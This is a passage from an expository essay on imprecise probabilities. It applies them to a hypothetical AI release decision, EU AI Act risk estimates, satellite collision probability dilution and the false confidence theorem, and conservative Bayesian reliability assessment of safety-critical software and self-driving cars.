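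Her argument is stronger against individuals than against institutions. She allows that someone could settle doubtful cases by a fixed policy, such as always accepting, and a regulator can write down its decision rule before any case arises. The regulator could then predict its own choices, though the evidence would not have determined which rule it wrote.

In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss defends permissive rules by comparing imprecise probabilities to moral dilemmas, in which a person may have good reasons on both sides and may choose either. Mahtani reports that Moss describes cases in which refusing both bets does not seem irrational, because the person has genuinely changed her mind between them, often after a long time and some mental effort. Mahtani accepts this but replies that someone who refuses two bets on the weather within a minute does not have that excuse.

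It could excuse a safety board that turns down two projects a year apart. But the board would still have lost the certain profit, and the people who bear the consequences of its decisions may care more about that loss than about whether its members were rational.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's standard. They argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without meeting them. The dispute has shown that a permissive rule can cost money in specially arranged sequences, but not that everyone needs a precise probability, since Γ-maximin avoids this problem in the two bets. Γ-maximin has other serious faults, though, which are easier to see in a decision about a real hazard.

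### Releasing an AI system

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a new AI system or delay it. Releasing it brings a gain of 1 unit, but if it causes a catastrophe, the loss is 1,000 units. The assessors put the probability $q$ of a catastrophe between 0.0001 and 0.01. Delaying is worth 0, and releasing is worth

$$1-1000q,$$

which runs from 0.9 at the low end of the range to −9 at the high end. Releasing is better than delaying if $q$ is below 0.001.

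Under Γ-maximin, the board delays, because the worst case for releasing is −9 and delaying gives 0. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit either choice, so they give the board little help in deciding. The Hurwicz rule gives releasing a score of $0.9-9.9w$, where $w$ is the weight on the worst case, so the board releases only if $w$ is below 1/11.

A Bayesian releases only if the mean of her prior for $q$ is below 0.001. The three kinds of prior that gave different answers in the Sandia problem also give different answers here.

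| Prior on $q$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 | Mean of $q$ | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in $q$ | 0.0051 | −4.05 |
| Uniform in $\log q$ | 0.0021 | −1.15 |
| Uniform in $1/q$ | 0.0005 | 0.53 |

An analyst who uses the log-uniform prior thinks that $q$ is as likely to be below 0.001 as above it. She still delays, because a release would do far more harm if $q$ is high than good if $q$ is low. If a study could reveal $q$ before the decision, she would pay up to 0.30 units for it, nearly a third of the gain from a release. Under Γ-maximin, the company would pay nothing for the study, because in the worst case it would show that $q$ is high and the company would delay anyway.

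In this decision, the Hurwicz weight has the same effect as a prior. A weight of 1/11 on the worst case gives the same result as a prior with a mean of exactly 0.001. The two methods differ when the options have different worst cases, as bets A and B do, because the Hurwicz rule then judges each option by a different probability.

### Other options and earlier decisions

Adding options shows how the permissive rules differ. Suppose the company could make a limited release, which gains only 0.3 units and halves the chance of catastrophe. Its expected value is $0.3-500q$, which ranges from 0.25 down to −4.7. It is better than delaying if $q$ is below 0.0006, and better than a full release if $q$ is above 0.0014. No value of $q$ makes it the best of the three options, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it, because neither alternative is better at every $q$ in the range. A board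 might like the limited release as a compromise, even though any member with a precise probability would vote for another option.

Interval dominance permits even more options. Suppose the company could waste 0.5 units on packaging and release the same system with the same risk. Releasing with the packaging is worth between −9.5 and 0.4, always 0.5 units less than releasing without it. Maximality and E-admissibility both exclude this option, but interval dominance permits it because its best value, 0.4, is higher than the worst value of each alternative.

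Γ-maximin's recommendation depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about delay. A delay might let a less careful competitor release a system first. If this adds between 0 and 0.012 to the chance of a catastrophe, delaying is worth between 0 and −12. Γ-maximin now favors release, because the lowest expected value of releasing, −9, is better than the −12 for delaying. A company that wanted to release could therefore justify doing so under a supposedly cautious rule by assuming a sufficiently dangerous competitor.

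Elga's problem can arise here without a bookmaker. Suppose the company must first spend 0.2 units on preparations that are useless unless it releases the system. E-admissibility permits the spending, because releasing afterwards would be worth 0.7 at the low end of the range. It then permits the company to delay, which leaves the company 0.2 units worse off than if it had delayed from the start. A Bayesian with a stable prior would make the preparations only if she expected to release.

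Sud's rule, extended to this case, would prevent the waste by making the company give up at the start, because only giving up guarantees an acceptable sequence. Any preparation cost, however small, would have this effect, although the rule would allow a release if preparation were free. That is a large sacrifice for consistency, and a binding plan would avoid it.

### What each side has chosen

The Bayesian has chosen a prior, and only its mean affects this decision. The assessors who use bounds have chosen two endpoints, and the board has chosen a rule. Under Γ-maximin, the decision depends only on the upper endpoint, and the company delays whenever that endpoint is above 0.001. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.002 would not change the decision, but if the assessors reduced it to 0.0009, the company would release.

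The bounds separate what the assessors know from how cautious the board wants to be. A board that receives the range as well as the figure of 0.0021 can see that the decision depends on whether $q$ is below 0.001, and can ask which experts would accept a value that low, and why. But the board still has to choose, and the Bayesians are right that a permissive rule does not explain that choice.

### How pessimistic a legal estimate should be

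Legislators face the same choice when they write a rule about risk. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and places heavier duties on systems that pose more risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not settle how to measure the probability or combine it with the severity. A cautious assessor could deliberately overestimate the risk by using the upper confidence limit of the probability. Someone who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower limit. In the release example, the expected loss would be 10 units at the upper end of the range and 0.1 at the lower.

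This gives companies some discretion, because they often assess their own systems under the Act. A provider with a system in one of the Act's listed critical areas can avoid the high-risk category by showing that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. For instance, a company might estimate the probability of harm from how often harm appears in its records, which gives zero if it has recorded none. It would then have a reason to collect as little data as possible.

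Suppose a regulator treats a system as high risk if the chance of serious harm in a single use is above 0.1%, and a company has run some independent trials without seeing any harm. The table compares three ways to estimate that chance.

| Trials without harm | Observed frequency | Bayesian mean, uniform prior | 95% upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.98% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
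| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

A company can stop after 100 trials if it may use the observed frequency, but it needs about 1,000 if it must use the Bayesian mean and about 3,000 if it must use the upper limit. Requiring a pessimistic estimate therefore gives companies a reason to test more, which is a practical argument for it even if nobody believes the upper limit is the true rate. Requiring the Bayesian mean also encourages testing, but a company that could choose its own prior could pass with far fewer trials. Neither the Bayesian mean nor the upper limit is available for a catastrophe that nobody can test for in repeated trials.

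The size of the risk also depends on how the event is defined. If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but with two million independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one harm in that year is 86%.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers a harm's severity before its probability. On this reading, a possible loss of 1,000 units would bring the system under scrutiny even at a very low probability. This makes the classification less dependent on a doubtful probability. But a low probability can still move a system into a lighter category later, and someone must then decide which end of the probability range to use.

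They recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations. This would stop a company from reporting only the most convenient figure. A regulator who received estimates of 0, 0.10% and 0.30% for the same 1,000 trials would know more than one who received a single number, but would still need a rule for choosing among them. If the regulator published that rule before the assessments began, companies could not choose a rule that would get their own systems approved.

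## Satellite collision warnings and the objection to precise probabilities

In satellite tracking, unlike in most of the cases so far, Bayesians are the ones being criticized. The engineer Michael Balch, the statistician Ryan Martin, and Scott Ferson, who also worked on the Sandia report, argue that a single probability can make a hazard look smaller because the data are worse.

### From two tracked positions to one probability

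When a satellite is due to pass close to another object in orbit, its operator has to decide whether to move it. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) describe the standard calculation in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Software estimates each object's position and velocity from radar, optical or GPS data, estimates the likely size of the errors, and projects both orbits forward to the moment of closest approach. The difference between the two projected positions is the predicted miss. The analyst centres a bell curve on it to represent the combined error, then considers only the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. If she treats both objects as spheres, they collide when the true miss distance in this plane is less than their combined radius $R$. The collision probability is the share of the bell curve that lies over a circle of that radius.

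If the predicted miss distance is zero and the error has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ along both axes of the plane, the probability is

$$P(\text{collision})=1-e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The table gives results for a combined radius of 20 metres, with a predicted miss of zero and of 100 metres.

| Position error per axis | Predicted miss of 0 m | Predicted miss of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.86 | almost 0 |
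| 20 m | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| 70 m | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 200 m | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

In the middle column, the tracking data always indicate a direct hit, yet the probability falls as the tracking gets worse. The total probability under the bell curve is always 1, so a wider curve has less of it over the same small circle. In the right-hand column, the probability rises at first, because a wider curve reaches the circle, and then falls for the same reason as in the middle column. Aerospace researchers call this fall "probability dilution". It is common because tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres, and to kilometres when the encounter is more than a week away.

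Balch and his co-authors accept the arithmetic. They describe a case in which two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one of them in a random direction. A more variable push then makes a collision less likely. A larger tracking error doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't move the satellite.

### What a threshold can miss

Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, explain that NASA, the French and Japanese space agencies and other major centres make decisions by comparing the collision probability with a threshold. Balch and colleagues report that NASA's conjunction team treated any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, model the team's practice as a manoeuvre at a probability of 0.0001. In the first table, the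 collision probability for a predicted direct hit is well above both figures when the error is 200 metres, but below both when it is 2,000 metres.

Even when two objects are heading for a direct hit, tracking errors will usually make the predicted miss distance greater than zero. The next table shows how often the computed collision probability would still exceed each threshold, again with a combined radius of 20 metres.

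| Position error per axis | Highest possible probability | Flagged above 0.00044 | Flagged above 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.005 | 91% | 98% |
| 400 m | 0.00125 | 65% | 92% |
| 1,000 m | 0.0002 | never | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | never | never |

Lowering the threshold helps, but each threshold has an error beyond which it never detects a collision. For a threshold of 0.00044, that error is about 34 times the combined radius, or 675 metres here. An operator who wanted a constant detection rate would need a different threshold for each encounter.

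### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. When the data are poor, it makes sense to give little support to "collision", but the rule then forces the analyst to give nearly full support to "no collision". With an error of 200 metres, she will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will not collide, whatever the tracking data show.

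They prove that something similar happens whenever an analyst turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown continuous quantity. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $X$ the data, and $\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)$ the probability that the analyst gives to the claim that the true value lies in the set $A$. The distribution must have a density that does not rise to infinity. Then for every $\theta$, and for every $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

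$$P_{\theta}\bigl(\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)\ge 1-\alpha\bigr)\ \ge\ p.$$

The outer probability refers to the data, which would vary if someone repeated the measurements while the truth stayed the same. So for any chosen level of confidence and any chosen frequency, some false claim will receive at least that much confidence at least that often.

The proof uses an interval around the true value so narrow that no likely data could give it much probability. The claim that the true value lies outside the interval is false, but it gets nearly all the probability. For instance, if a measurement has a standard error of 1 and the analyst uses a flat prior, an interval 0.1 wide never gets more than 4%. The claim that the true value lies outside it therefore always gets at least 96%, even if the interval is centred on the true value.

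The theorem fixes the truth and the level of confidence first, so the false claim can depend on both. It guarantees only that such a claim exists, not that anyone would care about it. For example, nobody asks whether a valve's mean life is outside one particular hour. Balch and colleagues say that analysts have to check, case by case, whether the affected claims are of practical interest. In satellite tracking they are, because the collision circle is tiny compared with the error.

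Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, admits that the existence of such claims is in a sense "obvious", and that this is partly why statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. He tries to identify which claims are at risk, and finds that those putting a linear combination of the unknowns above or below some value are basically safe. For normally distributed data and a flat prior, he proves that a false claim that the true value lies outside a convex region gets too much probability if the value is on the region's edge. "No collision" is such a claim, because it places the true miss outside a circle, which is convex. If the true miss is 20 metres and the error is also 20 metres, the analyst will give at least 61% probability to a miss of more than 20 metres, whatever she observes.

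The problem can be just as severe for other non-linear quantities. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) gives an example with two unknown limits whose true product is 10. One number is drawn at random between 0 and each limit. Given these two numbers and a standard default prior, the probability that the product of the limits lies between 4 and 16 almost never reaches a half.

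### The validity condition

Martin and his colleagues want a guarantee against such results. Their validity condition requires that, for every claim $A$, every level $\alpha$ and every true value $\theta$ outside $A$,

$$P_{\theta}\bigl(\underline{P}_X(A)\ge 1-\alpha\bigr)\ \le\ \alpha,$$

where $\underline{P}_X(A)$ is the lower probability after seeing the data. A false claim may then get a lower probability of 95% in at most 5% of data sets. The theorem shows that no single distribution of the usual kind can meet this condition for every claim.

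A belief function built from a confidence region can limit how often a false claim gets a high belief. Suppose an analyst has a method for drawing regions that contain the truth 99.9% of the time. She puts a mass of 0.999 on the region she gets and 0.001 on the set of all possible values. A false claim gets a belief of 0.999 only if the whole region lies inside it, which can happen only when the region misses the truth, or 0.1% of the time.

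*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method that does this at all levels at once. It scores each candidate value $\theta$ by how often data generated under $\theta$ would fit it at least as badly as the actual data do. The upper probability of a claim is the highest score among values that make it true, and the lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite claim. The method is called possibilistic because it takes the highest score where probability theory would add up probability over a region, so covering a small region doesn't in itself lower a claim's upper probability.

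For the satellites, the score of a candidate miss at distance $d$ from the predicted one is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. With a predicted miss of 100 metres, the closest point of the collision circle is 80 metres away, which gives these results:

| Position error per axis | Bayesian probability of collision | Possibilistic bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.00001 | 0 to 0.0003 |
| 70 m | 0.015 | 0 to 0.52 |
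| 200 m | 0.004 | 0 to 0.92 |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 0 to 0.999 |

The bounds now widen as the tracking gets worse. If the predicted miss distance is zero and the tracking error is 200 metres, they run from 0.005 to 1. The lower bound equals the Bayesian probability of collision, but the method leaves the remaining 0.995 uncommitted instead of assigning it to "no collision", as a Bayesian would.

Balch and colleagues recommend a simpler rule based on the same idea. The operator draws an ellipsoid with a radius of four standard errors around each object's estimated position and acts whenever the ellipsoids overlap. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the rule caps the chance of missing an impending collision at 0.227%, even if the two objects' errors are dependent in some unknown way.

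Bounds alone do not ensure validity. Balch and colleagues point out that a belief function that departs only slightly from a probability distribution can be almost as misleading as the distribution itself. Confidence boxes are p-boxes built so that the ranges read from their edges contain the truth at least as often as stated, but Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) report in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that a confidence box for the rate of an event can also show false confidence. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the analyst runs ten trials. Whatever the results, the box gives a belief of more than 0.53 to the false claim that the rate is outside the range from 9% to 11%, whereas a valid method would do so in at most 47% of data sets. The possibilistic method avoids this because its masses lie on nested sets, a property called consonance.

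At the other extreme, bounds of 0 and 1 satisfy the condition trivially, so Martin also wants the bounds to be as tight as validity allows. He reports that with large samples his method is as efficient as standard statistical methods.

### Confidence distributions

Some statisticians think the Bayesian figure is misleading but see no need for bounds. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) propose a confidence distribution, which looks like a Bayesian distribution but uses no prior. They build it directly for the distance between the satellites, so that each range from zero up to some limit contains the true distance at a rate equal to its stated confidence level.

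In the paper's worked case, the satellites' combined radius is 2.00 units and the true distance between them is 1.99, so they just touch. The predicted miss distance is 5, with an error of 2.5. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision, while the paper's interval runs from 0 to 8.63. The paper's method gives a collision a confidence of 22%, compared with about 5% from the Bayesian analysis with a flat prior. In repeated simulations, the paper's method wrongly assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only 5% of data sets.

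Martin and colleagues replied that the false confidence theorem also applies to confidence distributions. These are reliable for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than 2", but not for claims like "the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5". Martin and colleagues concede that a satellite navigator needs only one-sided claims, so Cunen and colleagues have a workable answer for this problem.

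The method's confidence values are hard to interpret as degrees of belief. With a combined radius of 20 metres, a predicted miss of 100 metres and an error of 2,000 metres, the confidence in a collision is 99.9%, because with data this poor, the predicted miss would nearly always be larger even if the objects were about to touch. That evidence does not justify believing that a collision is practically certain. Balch and colleagues acknowledge the old Bayesian complaint that a method can have good error rates and still give plainly counterintuitive results.

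### Is the flat prior at fault?

Morris and colleagues show that the standard collision probability is a Bayesian result with a hidden prior, which treats every possible miss position in the plane as equally likely. This seemingly neutral prior strongly favours larger distances. The area between 200 and 400 metres from the centre is three times the area within 200 metres, so a miss distance in the outer range is three times as likely under the prior.

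Having no reason to favour one miss over another doesn't mean that all of them occur equally often. Morris and colleagues think the figure may be justified as a Bayesian probability but can mislead as a long-run frequency. They combined the figures for all the Hubble Space Telescope's close encounters from 2021 to 2024 and got a total collision probability of about 0.012. The prior would have to match the real traffic for this to mean that 12 in 1,000 such telescopes would be hit over that period.

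Gelman, who published the boxer and wrestler problem, has also acknowledged a more general problem with flat priors. In *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) consider an experiment whose estimated effect is one standard error above zero, which most researchers would call weak evidence. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 84%, so a Bayesian should offer odds of 5 to 1. They say that Bayesians who regularly made such bets would have lost all their money long ago. They suggest that a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, may be more reasonable. This prior would reduce the odds to about 3 to 1.

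Gelman and Yao also criticize subjective priors. They argue that someone who could reliably put all her knowledge into a prior could just as well look at the data and write down her final opinion without Bayes' theorem. They still use Bayesian methods, but treat a prior as an assumption to test and revise. They concede that avoiding flat and weak priors would go against the great majority of Bayesian practice.

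However, a better prior would not remove the dilution. Suppose the operator has good evidence that the true misses are scattered evenly over a disc 10 kilometres in radius, so that about 4 encounters in a million are collisions. With an error of 2,000 metres and a predicted miss of zero, the probability of collision is still 0.00005. This is now also the correct frequency, since about 50 in a million encounters with that prediction and error would end in a collision.

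Balch and colleagues consider only encounters that will end in a collision, where the calculated collision probability is always low, whereas a Bayesian considers all encounters that look the same to the operator and is right to expect a miss in nearly all of them. Martin says the theorem holds for every prior, which is true because the theorem keeps the true miss distance fixed. If true miss distances vary as the prior says, a Bayesian's probabilities are correct on average. Martin accepts that committing to a probability is warranted when genuine prior information exists, so the two sides disagree mainly about cases in which nobody has such information.

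### Expected loss and error rates

A small probability can also justify action. Suppose a collision, including the debris it creates, would be as costly as 100,000 manoeuvres. At a probability of 0.00005, doing nothing has an expected cost of five manoeuvres, so the operator should move the satellite. Better still, she could pay for more precise tracking, which would be worth almost the cost of a manoeuvre because it would nearly always show that no move is necessary. Poor data therefore give a Bayesian who does this calculation no reason to relax.

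Operators who apply a fixed threshold don't make this calculation. *Consideration of Collision “Consequence” in Satellite Conjunction Assessment and Risk Analysis* (Hejduk, Laporte and colleagues, 2017) notes that the field has highly developed methods for estimating the likelihood of a collision but treats all collisions as about equally bad. The threshold is therefore partly to blame. But the expected loss still falls as the tracking gets worse. In this example, once the tracking error exceeds about 4,500 metres, the Bayesian would not move the satellite even if the predicted miss distance were zero.

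She can defend that decision by pointing to how many manoeuvres the alternative would require. If she moved the satellite whenever a 99.9% confidence region for the miss included a collision, then with an error of 2,000 metres she would have to act on any predicted miss under about 7.5 kilometres. With misses scattered over the 10-kilometre disc, that means about half of all encounters, and well over 100,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented. Balch and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They say that a region that includes a collision shows only that one is still plausible, and that when the possible collision is several days away, a prudent navigator will collect more data before deciding.

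Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing for NASA's conjunction programme in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, admit that the collision probability can create a false sense of safety when position errors are large. But they argue that operators should start by assuming that no manoeuvre is necessary and act only on evidence against that assumption. They would therefore treat diluted probabilities like any others. Cunen and colleagues also observe that experienced assessors use a high probability to identify dangerous encounters and don't take a low one as a guarantee of safety. That is sensible, but someone who sees only "99.995% safe" in a report would not know to read it that way.

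A strict Bayesian can add that her probability is what she should believe given her prior and these data, and that it was never meant to guarantee a particular error rate for each possible truth. Martin answers with a principle from the statisticians Nancy Reid and David Cox, who hold that a method is unacceptable if repeated use would give systematically misleading conclusions. It is fair to apply this principle to an agency that screens encounters every day with a prior it never checked.

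### When there are only opinions

Both the theorem and the validity condition need data and a statistical model. The model specifies how the data would vary if the truth were different, and without it the outer probability in both formulas has no meaning. Martin's review extends the method to problems without a full model, but the extended method still requires observations from some real process.

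An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% has not measured anything with a known error. The theorem therefore can't show that her figure is misleading, and no one can show that an interval from the same expert is valid. Lohn's triplets and the range for the release decision, for example, have no guaranteed error rate. To establish one, an analyst would have to study experts' errors on many similar questions with known answers, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

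The argument about probabilities adding up to 1 does apply to AI risk, as a warning. An expert who spreads her probability over a thousand ways AI might develop may give any particular disaster only 0.1%. Readers may then take the other 99.9% as evidence of safety, when it reflects only how many possibilities she listed.

Tests of AI systems do produce data, and in these tests false confidence can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a regulator treats a system as high risk if it causes serious harm in more than 0.1% of uses. After ten harmless trials, a uniform prior gives a 98.9% probability that the rate is above that limit. If the system never causes harm, every set of ten trials will assign this same high probability to a false claim.

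## Testing self-driving cars with a partly stated prior

An analyst who starts from a uniform prior needs about 1,000 harmless trials to bring the estimated chance of harm down to 0.1%. No number of trials will help an analyst who declines to choose any prior. Suppose she allows every possible distribution for the chance that a system fails on a given use. One of these distributions puts all its probability on 0.9, and it still does after 1,000 uses without a failure, because Bayes' theorem cannot give probability to values that had none. The same is true for 0.99, 0.999 and every other value short of 1, so her bounds stay at 0 and 1 however long the tests go on.

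In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers who assess safety-critical software state only the part of the prior they can defend, then take the worst result that any prior consistent with it could give. Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed the method at City, University of London, for systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied it to road tests of self-driving cars.

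### Walley's model of near-ignorance

Walley had an earlier remedy, the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a system that either works or fails, each prior in the model acts like a record of $s$ imaginary earlier trials, of which a share $t$ were failures. The analyst fixes $s$ and lets $t$ take any value between 0 and 1. If the system then fails $k$ times in $n$ real trials, the chance that it fails next time is

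$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

Before any trials this equals $t$, so the bounds are 0 and 1. After 1,000 trials without a failure, they run from 0 to $s/(1000+s)$.

| Prior | Chance of failure after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=1$ | 0 to 0.0010 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$ | 0 to 0.0020 |
| Uniform | 0.0010 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 |

The uniform prior is the member of the $s=2$ set with $t=1/2$. Jeffreys' prior, a common default that favours values near 0 and 1, is the member of the $s=1$ set with $t=1/2$.

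The model learns only because the analyst chose $s$. To bring the upper bound down to 0.0001, she needs 9,999 clean trials if $s$ is 1 and 19,998 if it is 2. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) explains that a related model is one of "near" ignorance because the modeller still has to supply a parameter.

A fixed $s$ can also make the model learn too quickly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that $s=2$ does this when some kind of failure has not yet occurred. Suppose an expert expects 5% of failures to be of a certain kind. With $s=2$, seeing 20 failures of other kinds cuts her estimate to 0.5%, although 20 such failures in a row would occur more than a third of the time if the true share were 5%.

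A more serious weakness is that the model works only if the records are perfect. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a tester records a failure as a success. A system that always fails could then produce a clean record, though with extremely small probability. The priors with $t$ close to 1 put nearly all their weight on such systems, so the upper bound returns to 1 and stays there. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) examines such limits, which arise when the analyst cannot observe the quantity of interest directly.

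### The worst prior that fits one statement

In the early 1990s, Britain's nuclear industry had to decide how far to trust the protection software of a new reactor, Sizewell B. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the software has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met this requirement. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a second, simpler protection system. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues investigated whether such reasoning is ever sound.

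Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the probability of failure is below 0.0001 and will say nothing more. Let $y$ be 0.0001 and let $x$ be her 1% of doubt. To find the matching prior with the highest expected probability of failure, push each portion of her probability as far up as her statement allows. The 99% goes to $y$ itself, and the 1% goes to certain failure, which gives

$$y(1-x)+x=x+y-xy=0.0101.$$

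Nearly all of this comes from the doubt. Her opinion alone would justify the Sizewell figure of 0.001 only if she were 99.91% sure that the probability is below 0.0001.

A single success changes the calculation, since a system that always fails cannot succeed. Bishop and colleagues prove that after $n$ demands without a failure, the worst prior still has only two points. It keeps $1-x$ at $y$, but the remaining $x$ moves down to some value $z$. The expected probability of failure is then

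$$y+w\,(z-y),\qquad w=\frac{x(1-z)^n}{x(1-z)^n+(1-x)(1-y)^n},$$

where $w$ is the probability left at $z$ after the tests. If $z$ is close to 1, the tests have all but ruled it out, and if it is close to $y$, it hardly raises the average. The most damaging value lies in between, roughly $1/(n+1)$ above $y$ when the doubt is small.

| Failure-free demands | Second point of the worst prior | Worst-case probability of failure |
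|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.000104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001004 |

After 1,000 demands, the worst case is about a tenth of what a uniform prior gives for the same tests. The conservative method produces the lower figure because the assessor began with a strong opinion, whereas someone with a uniform prior thinks, before testing, that the system's failure probability is 99.99% likely to be above 0.0001.

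A Bayesian who shares the assessor's opinion, but spreads the 99% evenly below 0.0001 and the 1% evenly above it, gets an estimate of about 0.00005 after 1,000 clean demands. The worst-case estimate is roughly twice that, which seems a modest drawback of leaving the shape of the prior unspecified.

However many demands the system handles, the worst case never falls below 0.0001, because the assessor's statement allows a prior that puts all of the 99% at that value. She can get a lower worst case if she gives some probability to the system having no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo develop this variant in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If she puts 90 of her 99 percentage points on a fault-free system, the worst case after 1,000 demands is about 0.000012. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple, formally verified program,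 but it is much harder to hold about a neural network.

### A different worst case for every question

The two-point prior in the table is the worst for the expected probability of failure, but it may not be the worst for other quantities. A regulator might instead ask how likely it is, after the 1,000 clean demands, that the true probability exceeds 0.0002. With the second point at 0.0011, the answer is 0.37%. A prior with that point just above 0.0002 fits the assessor's statement equally well but gives 0.91%, because the clean tests are weaker evidence against it. An analyst who reused the first prior, believing it was safely pessimistic, would report less than half the probability that the assessor's statement allows.

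A uniform prior has a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many demands a system must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will also handle the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only three facts about that prior, which are the probabilities it gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees on these three facts requires 46,861 demands. About nine-tenths of those demands are needed only because the assessor has dropped the uniform prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within each range, and hardly anyone who uses a uniform prior has evidence for those assumptions.

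### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 how far a self-driving car would have to travel to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so completing that distance without one would support the claim with 95% confidence in the classical sense. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

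The RAND calculation leaves out everything that engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) adds that knowledge using a new variant of conservative Bayesian inference, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the work. They assume that the car and its surroundings do not change during the test, and that each mile carries the same small chance of a death, independently of every other mile. In their example, a manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and before the road tests the assessor is 90% sure that it has succeeded. She also accepts that no car can have a fatality rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is.

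Let $c$ be her prior confidence, $g$ the manufacturer's goal and $p$ the human rate. If there are no deaths, the worst prior puts $c$ at $g$ and the rest just above $p$. Each mile without a death then multiplies the odds that the car is safe enough by $(1-g)/(1-p)$. To reach 95% confidence she needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\bigl(19(1-c)/c\bigr)}{p-g}$$

miles. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the others.

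| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives even odds that the car meets the goal needs almost exactly the RAND distance. If the assessor starts at 90% confidence, the 100 cars would need about three years instead of 12.5. The last row shows how heavily the required driving depends on the prior, since an assessor who starts at 95% can approve the car without any test driving.

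For claims close to the manufacturer's goal, the conservative method always requires more miles than the classical one, and no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal. The method requires far more miles if the car causes deaths during the test. After one death, the assessor who was 90% sure needs about 1.6 billion miles in total to claim that the car is as safe as a human driver, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior needs 435 million. For 43 deaths and a claim 20% better than the human rate, Zhao and colleagues get 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion from the uniform prior.

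Much of this increase comes from the lower limit of $10^{-15}$. A car with that fatality rate would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so the death counts most heavily against that rate, and the worst prior puts the whole 90% there. If the assessor raised the limit to $10^{-12}$, she would need about 0.9 billion miles instead of 1.6 billion, but few engineers could say which limit is right.

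### Who vouches for the 90%?

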